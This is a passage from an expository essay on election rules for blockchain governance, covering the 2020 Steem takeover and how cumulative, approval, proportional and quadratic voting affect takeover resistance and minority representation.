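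The entry for TRON's own rule differs from the one in Li and colleagues' table, which gives all three blockchains a current ratio of 1. The same paper describes TRON's rule as cumulative, and its formula for cumulative voting gives 19/9, or 2.11. Jeong's value of v = 1 for TRON leads to the same figure. A ratio of 1 would be correct if TRON used approval voting with 30 names. The 1 appears to be a mistake, and it matters because TRON already has as much protection against a takeover as any cap could give it, provided its defenders coordinate.

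### Forty-four minutes on Steem

In early 2020, TRON's founder, Justin Sun, bought Steemit Inc., the company that had launched Steem. The purchase gave him the coins the company had received at Steem's launch, about 20 percent of the supply. Steemit had promised never to vote with these coins, but Sun made no such promise when he bought the company. Steem's leading producers therefore changed the rules to stop five accounts from voting or transferring coins. Jeong describes the change as covert but reversible, and says the producers hoped to get a similar promise from Sun. Sun then promised in a blog post not to vote, but voted a few days later.

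On March 2, 2020, Sun's side replaced all 20 elected producers. Li and colleagues used the blockchain's own records to reconstruct what happened:

- In the first 27 minutes, three accounts locked up coins worth $7,469,573. Together with six other accounts, they then made the same account their proxy.
- In the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates one by one. Almost nobody had voted for them before, but they took all 20 elected seats. The old producers kept nearly all their votes, and each fell exactly 20 places.
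- In the last 9 minutes, the new producers repealed the restriction on the company's coins. Sun's side immediately used those coins to support the same 20 candidates, which made them almost impossible to defeat.

The proxy used every unit of its weight 20 times. Much of that weight came from accounts that people expected to stay neutral. Li and colleagues (2024) looked for voters who became active on the day of the takeover after at least a year of inactivity. They found a group of eight that had chosen the same proxy, including three cryptocurrency exchanges (Binance, Huobi and Poloniex) and three of the accounts that the old producers had restricted. The exchanges held large numbers of coins for customers. According to Jeong, they voted with these coins, then withdrew their votes and apologised. Binance and Huobi withdrew immediately, while Poloniex took about two and a half months.

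Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, found that the share of all Steem coins locked up for voting rose from about 50 percent to 65 percent that month. They suggest that the attackers used 15 percent of the supply. That estimate may be too high, because defenders could have locked up some of those coins in response.

On the day of the takeover, a prominent member of the community began a campaign against it, asking holders either to make him their proxy or to vote for the candidates then ranked 22 to 42 and use all 30 votes. Within a day, holders had changed their votes or proxies nearly 40,000 times, a hundred times the usual daily number. By the fifth day, those who had joined the campaign had three times as much weight as those who hadn't changed their ballots. After ten days, every candidate on the list had gained votes, while most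 of the community's other candidates had lost some.

The campaign did not drive Sun's side out. On March 20, the old producers and much of the community moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded the company's coins. Newcomers later filled all 20 of Steem's elected seats, and only one of them had produced a block before the takeover.

The 2024 study measured how concentrated power had become by crediting each block to the voters who supported its producer, in proportion to their weight. Before the takeover, the 49 most influential voters accounted for half of the blocks. On the day of the takeover, the top two accounted for half. After the split, it took the top five voters to reach half on Steem and the top 29 on Hive.

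### What cumulative voting would have changed

Coordinated defenders would have needed much less weight under cumulative voting. Four seats would have been enough to block the repeal and keep the company's coins frozen, so defenders with 100 units could have given 25 to each of four candidates. To win 17 seats, the attackers would then have needed 17 × 25 = 425 units instead of 100. Approval voting with a cap of four votes each would have given the same protection.

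But the defenders weren't coordinated on the afternoon of March 2. The attackers faced ballots that holders had already cast, some of them years earlier. Just over half of the 73,430 people who had ever voted on Steem never changed their choice of candidates. The attackers therefore had to beat only the total of the community's fourth-strongest candidate, not the community's full voting weight. Under cumulative voting, they would have needed 17 times that candidate's total, but the total would have been smaller because voters would have split their weight among candidates.

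The community's instructions would also have had to change. Under approval voting, a voter can support 21 candidates and give each one full weight. Under cumulative voting, 100 units spread evenly over 21 candidates give each only 4.8, so an attacker could win 17 seats with 81 units. The right instruction would have been to support only four candidates.

Cumulative voting wouldn't have stopped the exchanges from voting with their customers' coins, and it wouldn't have given the community more time. The 2024 study suggests countering the speed of the attack with a delay before new votes take effect, which would have given the defenders time to organise while the old producers were still in office.

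Cumulative voting would also have strengthened the company in the long run. If the company had locked up all its coins and voted with them, its 20 percent of the supply would have given it at least 20 percent of the votes. Winning four of Steem's 20 seats takes only 4/21 of the votes, or 19 percent, so the company could have won four seats and blocked every change to the rules. Under approval voting with 30 names, a united majority of other holders could have kept it from winning any seats.

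Deadlock would also have been likely under cumulative voting, because two sides that each had between 19 and 81 percent of the votes could block each other's changes. A similar conflict on a company board can continue for years, but coin holders can leave with a copy of the ledger, as the Steem community did.

In December 2021, EOSIO had a dispute like Steem's when Block.one, the company that launched it, planned to transfer about 6 percent of the coin supply to another company. The leading producers stopped Block.one from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The takeover ratio was 1 on both blockchains, so the voting rule can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that the company had fewer coins and that EOSIO's holders concentrated more of their weight on the leading candidates.

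### Simulating a change of rule

To see how different rules would work with actual ballots, Li and colleagues collected voting records from 56,119 voters on EOSIO, 67,605 on Steem and 115,508 on TRON. They focused on July 2018 to July 2020. For each day, they calculated how much weight an attacker would have needed to win k seats if nobody else changed their vote. They repeated the calculation for approval voting with caps from 1 to 30 and for cumulative voting.

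The researchers had to guess how voters would respond to a new rule. For a lower approval cap, they assumed voters would keep the candidates they had supported longest and drop the newest. For cumulative voting on EOSIO and Steem, they assumed voters would divide their weight evenly among all the candidates they already supported, which was the most common split among TRON voters. For approval voting on TRON, they assumed voters would give full weight to each candidate already on their ballots.

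| Blockchain | Most resistant to takeover | In between | Least resistant to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOSIO | Approval with 30 names | Approval with 1 to 15 names, all fairly similar | Cumulative |
| Steem | Approval with 1 name | Approval with higher caps, in descending order | Cumulative, about level with approval with 17 or 30 names |
| TRON | Cumulative, about level with approval with 1 name | Approval with higher caps, in descending order | Approval with 19 or 30 names |

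Cumulative voting thus did worst for EOSIO and Steem, though only narrowly on Steem, and best for TRON.

Lowering an approval cap has two opposing effects on a takeover. The attacker needs more voting weight because each unit can count toward fewer candidates. But the community's candidates also lose votes, which reduces the weight needed to beat them. They lose fewer if voters agree on which candidates to keep. TRON's voters mostly agreed, but EOSIO's voters had very different priorities, so their remaining votes would have been scattered. On EOSIO, the two effects almost cancelled out.

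The results for cumulative voting depend heavily on the assumption that voters would split their weight evenly. Suppose EOSIO's voters have 100 units in total and all support the same candidates, and an attacker wants 15 of the 21 seats.

| Names on each ballot | Weight per candidate under cumulative voting | Weight the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3 | 214 |
| 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 100 |
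| 20 | 5 | 75 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 50 |

Under approval voting with 30 names, the attacker would need 100 units in every case. Cumulative voting is more resistant if each ballot has seven to 14 names, and less resistant if it has more than 15. With fewer than seven names, the community leaves 15 seats open to the attacker.

The simulation's poor result for cumulative voting suggests that most of the weight behind EOSIO's leading candidates came from people who voted for many candidates. This is consistent with nearly half of EOSIO's voters choosing fewer than five, because the simulation weights votes by coins.

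Comparing cumulative voting with one-name approval voting shows how much the even split matters. The two rules are equivalent for a coordinated group, but in the simulations for Steem, one-name approval voting did best and cumulative voting did worst. The only difference is that voters put all their weight on one candidate under one-name approval voting and spread it evenly over their whole ballot under cumulative voting.

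If the rule actually changed, voters might spread their weight less widely. Someone who votes for 20 candidates on EOSIO knows that the twentieth takes nothing from the first. TRON's voters know that each extra name reduces the weight they can give the others, and a large share of them chose only one. This may partly explain why EOSIO and TRON were each most resistant under a rule they already used. It doesn't explain Steem, where a cap of one would have been better than the existing cap of 30.

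Voters can also concentrate too much weight on one candidate. In February 2020, TRON's leading producer had more than seven times as many votes as the one in second place. An attacker seeking 19 of the 27 seats only has to match the producer in ninth place, so the leader's extra votes did not help prevent a takeover. Li and colleagues also calculated how many of the largest voters would have to combine their weight to take over each blockchain. The number fell to one on Steem in the month of the takeover. It had already reached one on TRON in October 2019, although nobody took over TRON.

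Li, Xu and Duan also measured individual power by removing one voter at a time and counting how many seats changed hands. Before February 2020, one voter could change up to 20 percent of the seats on any of the three blockchains. On Steem, the figure rose to nearly 100 percent during the takeover. On TRON, it jumped in November 2019 and stayed high, while on EOSIO it fell. A single holder could still have a large effect on TRON's elections under cumulative voting, but the rules are hard to compare this way because the blockchains also distributed their coins differently.

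In their takeover paper, Li and colleagues conclude that approval voting with a low cap would suit all three blockchains. They also suggest a reserve of voting weight for defence. On Steem, the cap would be four, and the reserve's votes would automatically go to the four candidates with the most other votes. The weight an attacker needs would rise by 4.25 times the size of the reserve. But if an attacker got four of his own candidates ahead of the community's favourite, the reserve's votes would go to them instead. The plan would therefore need some way to prevent this switch during an attack.

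### The case for letting voters support many candidates

A committee should also be honest and competent, but voters often know little about the candidates. *Scaling Blockchains* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2023) finds that approval voting still produces committees that approach the best possible one very quickly as the number of voters grows, even though the best way to vote can be too difficult to calculate. If enough voters take part, approval voting can be more efficient and robust than giving each voter a single vote or choosing producers by a coin-weighted lottery.

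Suppose there are ten candidates, five of them honest, and each voter has a 60 percent chance of judging any candidate correctly. Under approval voting, if voters support everyone they think is honest, honest candidates get about 60 percent approval and dishonest ones about 40 percent. If each voter instead has a single vote and gives it at random to someone she thinks is honest, each honest candidate gets about 12 percent of the votes and each dishonest one about 8 percent. Chance can more easily reverse this smaller gap. An election with single votes therefore needs more than eight times as many voters to make an honest candidate as likely to beat a dishonest one as under approval voting.

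Cumulative voters can get most of this advantage by dividing their weight evenly among everyone they think is honest, which in the example works almost as well as approval voting. But the same even split made EOSIO and Steem easier to take over in the simulations. A community using cumulative voting therefore has to choose between spreading its votes widely to identify honest candidates and concentrating them to resist an attack. Approval voters don't have to make this choice, but a high cap lets an attacker reuse votes too.

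The argument is strongest when many people make independent judgments. In coin-weighted voting, a few large holders can outweigh thousands of small ones, and a proxy replaces many judgments with one. According to Li, Xu and Duan, about half of the coins on the three blockchains were not used to vote in elections between 2018 and 2020. If voters mostly copy one another or the largest holders decide together, adding more small voters won't improve the result much.

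### Lisk's switch to cumulative voting

At least one blockchain, Lisk, has replaced approval voting with a cumulative rule. Lisk elected 101 delegates (block producers) and let each account vote for up to 101 of them, with all of the account's coins counting toward each. In *3 New DPoS LIPs*, Gagnebin (2019) proposed that voters instead divide their coins among up to ten delegates.

One reason was that approval voting encouraged delegates to trade votes. If two delegates have 100 coins each and vote only for themselves, each gets 100 votes. If they also vote for each other, each gets 200. Under cumulative voting, each has to give up a vote for herself to give one to the other, so trading equal numbers of votes leaves both with 100.

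The old rule also made it hard for newcomers to win a seat. A delegate with the support of about 5 percent of all coins might fail. At the same time, somebody with 41 percent of the supply could replace all 101 delegates, according to Gagnebin, in *Introduce vote locking periods and new vote weight definition*. The thresholds show how much the new rule changes if voters can divide their weight freely:

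| Votes needed, as a share of those cast | Old rule (v = 101) | Cap of 34 | Cumulative (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be sure of one seat | 50% | 25.2% | 1.0% |
| To be sure of the 68 seats needed to change the rules | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| To be sure of all 101 seats | 50% | 74.8% | 99.0% |

Jeong recommends a cap of 34 for Lisk, which would have raised the takeover ratio from 1 to 2, as cumulative voting does. But Lisk also wanted to help newcomers and discourage vote trading, and cumulative voting serves those goals much better.

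Lisk considered other changes. One member of its forum suggested lowering the cap from 101 to 20, and another wanted to raise it to 131. Lisk's researchers had first proposed one vote per account, which would have produced similar thresholds but required voters to use several accounts to support several delegates. Gagnebin's proposal avoided that inconvenience.

The proposal also limited a delegate's total votes to ten times the number of coins she locked up in support of herself, so 1,000 locked coins allowed her at most 10,000 votes. This was meant to make delegates risk their own money, but it could also make a takeover harder to resist. Supporters can't concentrate their votes on a trusted delegate who owns few coins, while an attacker with plenty of coins can easily meet the requirement for his own candidates.

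Lisk scheduled the upgrade to the new voting system for about August 21, 2021. It did not carry over old votes, so every holder had to vote again. This avoided a problem assumed in the simulations for EOSIO and Steem, where voters keep a long list of names from an approval ballot and spread their weight thinly across all of them.

### When a few holders own most of the coins

Under the new rule, one holder would need about 99 percent of the votes to win all 101 seats, so Gagnebin was right to expect that controlling every delegate would be "virtually impossible". But a holder needs only 68 seats to control Lisk's rules, and can win those with more than two-thirds of the votes. When many coins are not voting, that may be much less than two-thirds of the supply.

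Gagnebin also explains why a blockchain can't give large accounts less weight per coin. Nobody can tell whether a thousand small accounts belong to a thousand people or to one, so a large holder could avoid the penalty by dividing her coins among many accounts. South Korea's 3 percent cap on large shareholders in audit committee elections works only because shareholders and their related parties can be legally identified. The 2024 study of the Steem takeover suggests giving more weight to voters with a good reputation or a long record of participation. That could slow a newcomer who has just bought many coins, but it could also protect established holders from legitimate challengers.

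Proxies can concentrate power even where coins are more evenly spread. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Zhuolun Li, 2026) proposes secure delegation networks to reduce this imbalance. Polkadot, the blockchain examined in *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (2023), uses approval ballots but counts them proportionally, so a majority doesn't automatically win every seat.

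## Counting rules that limit what an approval ballot can carry

Voters on Polkadot and EOSIO both list the candidates they support, but the two blockchains count the lists differently and so can elect very different committees. Under plain approval voting, every candidate on a list gets the voter's full weight. Other counting rules divide that weight among the candidates, or reduce it each time one of them wins a seat.

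In this example, 100 voters fill five seats. The majority has 60 voters and the minority has 40, and each side has five candidates. The table lists the majority's seats first, then the minority's. In the middle column, each side spreads its support evenly over all its candidates. In the last column, each side supports the number of candidates that guarantees it the most seats.

| Counting rule | Support spread over five | Safest ballots |
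|---|---|---|
| Approval voting without a cap | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Approval voting with a cap of two | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| Equal division among the names | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| Quadratic voting | 5–0 | 4–1 |
| Proportional counts | 3–2 | 3–2 |

Only a proportional count gives the minority its two seats when nobody has told its voters how many names to mark.

### The recommended cap

Jeong's recommended cap on the number of names per ballot is n−k+1, where n is the size of the committee and k is the number of votes it needs to change its rules. For a committee of five that needs four votes, the cap is two. An attacker then needs twice the defenders' weight, as under cumulative voting, but each voter can give two candidates her full support from a single account.

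Smaller groups lose some protection, as they did on the nine-seat committee. Cumulative voting guarantees a 20 percent minority a seat, but a cap of two does not.

The recommendation is less useful for a body that decides by simple majority. If three votes out of five are enough, every cap gives the same takeover ratio, so the largest cap that keeps the ratio at its maximum is no cap. The majority of 60 then wins every seat. Most town councils and company boards decide by simple majority, so they need another reason to choose a cap, such as minority representation.

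Changing k, the number of votes needed to change the rules, can matter more than changing the cap. With 21 seats, the highest possible ratio is 1 when k is 11, 2.1 when k is 15, and 10 when k is 20. Jeong points out that each additional vote required raises the ratio by more than the one before. The disadvantage is that when k is 20, any two members can block a change.

A cap also leaves voters with a coordination problem. With a cap of two, the majority needs to spread its 120 votes over three candidates, 40 each. If all 60 voters mark the same two favourites, the minority can spread its 80 votes over three candidates and take control of the committee.

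### Dividing a vote equally among the names

Peoria, Illinois, has used an equal-division ballot for its five at-large council seats since 1991. A voter can mark up to five names. If she marks two, each gets two and a half votes.

Political scientists call the same count, without the limit on names, satisfaction approval voting. In *Satisfaction Approval Voting*, Brams and Kilgour define a voter's satisfaction as the fraction of her approved candidates who win. The count elects the committee with the highest total satisfaction. A voter who approves j candidates adds 1/j to the total for each one elected, so the winners are the candidates with the most votes after each ballot is divided equally among its approved candidates.

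When a voter's vote is split equally among the candidates she approves, the rule works like cumulative voting, except that she can't give one of them more than another. This restriction hardly matters for a group, or for an owner with several accounts, because different ballots can name different candidates. The thresholds are therefore the same as under cumulative voting, and so is the risk of supporting too many candidates.

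In one of Brams and Kilgour's examples, nine voters fill two seats. Five approve A and B, and four approve C. Approval voting elects A and B, with five votes each to C's four. Splitting each voter's one vote equally among the candidates they approve gives A and B 2.5 votes each and C 4, so C wins a seat and every voter has at least one approved candidate on the committee. But if C's supporters run a second candidate and approve both, those two candidates get two votes each, and A and B win both seats.

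Brams and Kilgour count this as an advantage because it discourages groups from running several near-identical candidates. Illinois parties faced the same problem when deciding how many candidates to nominate. In another of Brams and Kilgour's examples, four voters approve A and B, three approve C and three approve D. Equal division gives the two seats to C and D. The four voters make up 40 percent of the electorate, enough to guarantee one of the seats, but they lose it by approving two candidates.

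Equal division also brings back the incentive to vote for one candidate. As with a split cumulative ballot, half a vote each for A and B can't be worth more in a large election than a full vote for A or a full vote for B, whichever is worth more. Brams and Kilgour suggest that a cautious voter may still mark several names, because a single name leaves her either fully satisfied or not satisfied at all. That may describe how voters feel about the result, but half a vote is only half as likely as a full vote to decide a close race.

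Approval voting and equal division belong to a larger family, which Bardal (2023), in *Size Approval Voting Rules*, studied for elections with one winner. Each rule in the family sets a weight for every ballot size, and the weight can never rise as the ballot gets longer. Every name on a ballot gets the weight for its size:

| Rule | One name | Two names | Three names | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
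| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal division | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Square-root weights | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Approval voting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bardal found that many of these rules are particularly vulnerable to bullet voting, in which a voter names only one candidate. If adding a second name reduces the weight of the first at all, a voter has some reason to leave the second off. She also showed that a computer can quickly work out whether a voter can make a given candidate win by changing their ballot.

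Weights between those of approval voting and equal division can also give intermediate results. With square-root weights and five seats, the majority can mark four names and give each 60 × 0.5 = 30 votes. The minority can give two candidates only 40 × 0.707 = 28.3 votes each, so just one of them wins a seat. The result is 4–1, compared with 5–0 under approval voting and 3–2 under equal division. If the majority marks all five of its candidates, each gets 26.8 votes and the minority wins two seats.

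### Counts that use up a voter's influence

Equal division charges a voter for every name she marks, even if the candidate loses. A proportional count charges her only for winners.

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed one such count in the 1890s, now called proportional approval voting. A committee scores 1 point from a voter who approves one of its members, 1 + 1/2 from a voter who approves two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 for three, and so on. The committee with the highest total wins. If both sides in the example approve their full slates, each additional seat adds this much to the score:

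| | First seat | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60 voters) | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Minority (40 voters) | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 10 | 8 |

The five largest numbers are 60, 40, 30 and the two 20s, so the majority wins three seats and the minority two.

Peters (2021) notes in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that when voters divide into separate parties like this, the count gives the same result as the d'Hondt method, which many countries use to share out seats among party lists. A party with share s of the votes adds s/k with its k-th seat. To keep it from winning that seat, its opponents would need n−k+1 seats, the last of which adds at most (1−s)/(n−k+1). The party's s/k is larger whenever s is above k/(n+1), which is also the threshold under cumulative voting. But voters under this count can approve every candidate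 they like, while cumulative voters have to support the right number of candidates to get the seats they are entitled to.

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed another method in the same decade. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* explains it with imaginary money. Suppose each voter earns one coin a day and a seat costs 120 coins. As soon as a candidate's supporters have 120 coins between them, the candidate wins and those supporters go back to zero coins. The majority can buy a seat every two days and the minority every three, so the majority wins seats on days 2, 4 and 6, and the minority on days 3 and 6, which fills the committee.

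The method of equal shares gives voters all their money at the start. With five seats at 100 coins each, every voter gets five coins. The majority has 300 coins, enough for three seats, and the minority has 200, enough for two. In each round, the rule elects the candidate whose supporters can split the cost at the lowest price per person. Sometimes seats are still empty when no remaining candidate is affordable, and a second rule has to fill them.

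Real voters don't divide neatly into two slates. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) gives a more complicated example with five seats and ten voters. Six voters approve the same five candidates. Of the other four, two approve only P, one approves Q and R, and one approves Q and S. Approval voting gives the majority's candidates every seat. Equal division gives 1.2 votes to each of the majority's candidates, 2 to P and 1 to Q, so the majority wins four seats and P wins one. Proportional approval voting elects three of the majority's candidates along with P and Q, even though the minority did not agree on a slate.

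A count can also favour the minority too much. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a committee gets one point for each voter who approves at least one of its members, and no more if she approves several. In the same example, the six voters may win only one seat, because a second seat for them adds nothing to the score.

Researchers have defined guarantees for such cases. The weakest, justified representation, applies to any group that agrees on at least one candidate and makes up at least 1/n of the voters, where n is the number of seats (20 percent for five seats). At least one member of the group must approve somebody on the committee. Proportional justified representation extends this to larger groups. With five seats, a group of 40 percent that agrees on two candidates must have at least two winners approved by somebody in it. All three proportional counts meet both guarantees if proportional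 approval voting compares whole committees. A quicker version of proportional approval voting, which adds one member at a time, can fail to meet them when there are more than five seats.

### Leaving out a candidate who will win anyway

If a voter's influence falls each time one of her candidates wins, she can gain by hiding her support for a candidate who doesn't need it. In an example from Peters, five voters fill three seats by proportional approval voting. Three approve A, B and C, and two approve A, B and D. A, B and C win. If one of D's supporters approves only D, then D takes C's seat. She gets all three of her candidates because the other voters elect A and B without her help.

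The literature calls this free-riding. Peters proved that no proportional rule can prevent it, even if "proportional" means only that a candidate must win when at least 1/n of the voters approve only that candidate. The proof also assumes that the rule never elects a candidate nobody approves. Peters used a computer search to show that no rule meets all these conditions in a small election, then extended the result to larger elections by hand. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves a similar result for ballots on which voters approve parties instead of candidates.

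Approval voting without a cap avoids this problem for a voter who likes her approved candidates equally and only wants as many of them as possible to win. Withdrawing approval from one may help another win a seat, but it never increases the number of them who win. According to the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), uncapped approval voting is the only rule in a broad class of scoring rules that resists manipulation in this sense. A voter who prefers some of her approved candidates to others can still have reason to leave one out, as in the contest for the last seat.

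Free-riding is risky for a voter who doesn't know how others will vote, because a candidate loses if too many supporters leave out the same name. Sinay and Gonen asked how many other ballots a voter must know before she can safely leave out a name. With N voters and n seats, N/n ballots can be enough under proportional approval voting. In an election with 100 voters and five seats, a voter who knows that 20 others have marked only A can safely leave A out, because those 20 are enough to elect A. Her support for her second candidate then counts in full instead of by half. If she knows 15 ballots or fewer, leaving out a name always carries some risk.

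Sinay and Gonen find this worrying for large committees, because with ten seats a voter may need to know only a tenth of the ballots. But the voter needs particular ballots, and a poll of 20 typical voters wouldn't be enough because most of them would probably mark several names or support somebody else. The result is more worrying for a union branch or a party that knows its own members' plans. It also doesn't cover voters willing to take a small risk.

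Sinay and Gonen propose a family of counting rules to make free-riding harder. Under these rules, a voter's influence falls more slowly as more candidates she approves win. The j-th winner she approves adds d/(j+d−1) to the score. With d = 1, this is proportional approval voting, and as d rises it approaches approval voting. The table applies their formulas to the example with 100 voters and five seats. The third column shows the share of voters a united group needs to win one seat against a united opposition.

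| d | Seats with full slates | Share needed for one seat | Known ballots at which leaving out a name is still risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | 16.7% | up to 15 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 25% | up to 24 |
| 4 | 4–1 | 33.3% | up to 32 |
| 10 | 5–0 | 41.7% | up to 40 |

The last two columns rise together because both depend on how many supporters a candidate needs to be sure of winning. A voter can free-ride without risk only if she knows that enough other people will elect the candidate, so if a small group can do that, she needs to know only that group's ballots. When a rule requires a larger group, free-riders need to know more ballots and minorities need more votes to elect somebody.

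In this example, d = 2 looks like a good compromise because the minority of 40 keeps both seats and a free-rider needs to know much more. But a minority of 20 would lose the seat it wins with d = 1.

### Polkadot's count

On Polkadot, coin holders called nominators elect validators, who check transactions and add blocks to the ledger. Each nominator can list up to 16 candidates, and the network counts the lists with a version of Phragmén's method. Polkadot's official guide, *Proof of Stake Consensus*, updated in June 2026, still describes this kind of election. The number of validators has grown from about 300 in 2023 to 600 under a later referendum, *Increase validator set size to 600*.

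After choosing the winners, the count divides each nominator's coins among the winning validators she supported. In an example from Polkadot Wiki's *Phragmen*, five nominators with 15 coins between them elect three validators. The winners have 11, 9 and 7 coins of approval, or 27 in total, because a nominator's coins count in full for every validator she supports. After the division they have about 6.8, 4.5 and 3.6, which add up to 15 before rounding because each coin now counts only once.

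Cevallos and Stewart (2020), in *A verifiably secure and proportional committee election rule*, were more concerned about an attacker winning too many seats than about minorities winning too few, which is the focus of most work on proportional voting. Polkadot is secure as long as fewer than a third of its validators are malicious. They therefore try to maximize the lowest number of coins per seat behind any possible group of winners.

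In the five-seat example, a 5–0 committee has 60 voters behind its five seats, or 12 per seat. A 4–1 committee has 15 voters behind each of the majority's seats. A 3–2 committee has 20 behind every seat, and no other split gives its least-supported seat as many. In this example, preventing over-representation therefore leads to the same result as protecting the minority.

Finding the best committee by this measure can be too slow for a large election. Cevallos and Stewart's rule, Phragmms, guarantees a minimum that is at least 1/3.15 of the best possible one. It also guarantees proportional justified representation, which means that a nominator can't win extra seats by splitting her coins among several accounts.

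*Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* tested several counting rules on 496 Polkadot elections held between July 2021 and May 2023, each with 18,000 to 48,000 voters. For most of the rules, the researchers calculated how many coins a newcomer would need to replace some of 300 validators if nobody else changed their votes. The table shows these amounts as percentages of the coins already voting. The last column shows the takeover ratio under cumulative voting with perfectly coordinated defenders.

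| Validators replaced | Approval voting | Equal division | Phragmén | Coordinated cumulative voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 50 |
| 150 | 27 | 40 | 79 | 99 |

Phragmén's method gave Polkadot about four-fifths of the protection that perfect coordination would have provided, even though nominators only listed validators they trusted. On Steem, voters would have needed instructions to get close to that level of protection from cumulative voting. Approval voting made it harder for a newcomer to win a single seat but much easier to win a third of the seats.

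The different counts elected mostly the same candidates. Approval voting and Phragmén's method agreed on an average of about 263 of the 300 validators. But under approval voting, an average of 28 losing candidates had enough support from unrepresented voters to violate justified representation. Equal division did little better, with 25, while the proportional counts had none. Phragmén's method and Phragmms gave almost identical results, so the stronger guarantee would have made little difference in these elections.

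The comparison assumes that nominators would have submitted the same lists under every rule. That seems doubtful for equal division, which penalises long lists. The comparison may also understate how lopsided approval voting could become. The 31 largest nominators held more than half the voting weight, and many supported separate lists of their own validators. If several had agreed on a common list, they could have won far more seats under approval voting.

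Nominators also had a financial reason to choose carefully, because the network could confiscate their coins if a validator they supported broke the rules. *Changes on Polkadot in March 2026* (2026) describes a plan under which validators must put at least 10,000 of their own coins at risk and nominators will later stop being liable. Cevallos and Stewart's measure originally represented both the coins an attacker needs to win seats and the coins that supporters could lose after an attack. Once nominators are no longer liable, it will represent only the first.

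The count is also much harder to run than in approval voting or cumulative voting, which only require adding up each candidate's total. Every computer on a blockchain normally repeats every calculation, so Polkadot lets outside operators work out the result and submit it for checking. On June 30, 2026, one of these elections failed to finalise and went into a loop of repeated attempts.

### Sharing out a public budget

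Some cities let residents vote on how to spend public money, a practice called participatory budgeting. These cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a majority that agrees on its projects can spend the whole budget. A cumulative ballot lets residents show how much they care about each project, but whether small groups get any projects funded still depends on the counting rule. In *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (2020), Skowron and colleagues consider how to combine such ballots with a limited budget.

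The Swiss city of Aarau combined a cumulative ballot with a proportional count in 2023, when residents had 50,000 francs to divide among 33 proposed projects. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 people voted and that each had to spread ten points over at least three projects. This minimum prevented bullet voting. If points come in whole numbers, a voter could give at most eight to one project.

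The city then used the method of equal shares, with real prices. Each voter's share of the budget was about 29 francs. A project could be funded only if its supporters could cover its cost from what was left of their shares. A hundred supporters who hadn't spent anything could afford a project of about 2,900 francs, however many other people preferred something else.

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects, while the usual count would have funded seven, which were more expensive. Every district received some of the money, which would not have happened under the usual count. Both counts use the same ballots, so differences in turnout or taste can't explain the different results. But voters knew in advance that the city would use equal shares, and some might have divided their points differently under another rule.

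Funding more projects doesn't necessarily produce a better result. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) found in data from earlier elections that equal shares often rejects one of the four most popular projects, which the usual count would have funded. An expensive project can have many supporters whose shares can't pay for it. A city that needs one large playground may prefer the usual count if equal shares would fund several benches instead.

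*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) adapted the method for a panel of 38 residents, who reviewed 121 proposals in the 2025 Kultur Komitee and divided 378,901 francs among 43 of them. Each resident had an equal individual budget. The residents also worked in groups, each with its own budget and responsible for one of eight goals the panel had chosen. This let residents use one budget for their personal preferences and another for what they had agreed was good for the community.

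The method of equal shares has the same weakness as other proportional counts. If a voter is sure that others will pay for a popular project, she can give it no points and save her francs for something else. Aarau's minimum of three projects doesn't prevent this, since she can choose three that need her help.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting puts a rising price on votes. One vote for a candidate costs one unit of the voter's budget, two votes cost four, and three cost nine. A voter with budget w can therefore cast any votes x_1, x_2, …, x_m that satisfy

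x_1² + x_2² + … + x_m² ≤ w.

Cumulative voting also gives each voter a fixed budget, but every vote uses the same amount of it. Under quadratic voting, the number of units used is the square of the votes given to a candidate, so concentrating support yields fewer votes. A voter with 100 units can give one candidate ten votes or four candidates five votes each, which doubles her total from 10 to 20.

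Under quadratic voting, a voter who divides one unit equally among j candidates gives each candidate 1/√j of a vote. These are the square-root weights from the earlier table, so a majority of 60 citizens wins four of the five seats and a minority of 40 wins one. Quadratic voting gives voters more reason than cumulative voting to support several candidates, but it protects minorities less.

With coins, an owner's voting power depends on how she divides them among accounts. Suppose two owners hold 60 and 40 coins, each in a single account. The larger owner can give three candidates √20 ≈ 4.5 votes each, and the smaller owner can give two candidates the same number, so they split the five seats 3–2. But if the smaller owner moves her coins into 40 accounts with one coin each, she can give 17.9 votes to each of five candidates. The larger owner, still using one account, can't give any candidate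 more than √60 ≈ 7.7 votes, so she loses all five seats to an owner with two-thirds as many coins.

Circle's *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that this problem affects almost every rule that gives large accounts fewer votes per coin. In its example, an account with four coins has two votes, but four accounts with one coin each have four votes in total. Without fees or a minimum account size, an attacker could keep splitting her coins and gain votes without limit. Fees and minimums prevent this, but an attacker who chooses the best number of accounts still gets votes roughly in proportion to her coins. Ordinary holders may not think splitting is worth the fees, so a rule meant to protect them can leave them weaker than one vote per coin would.

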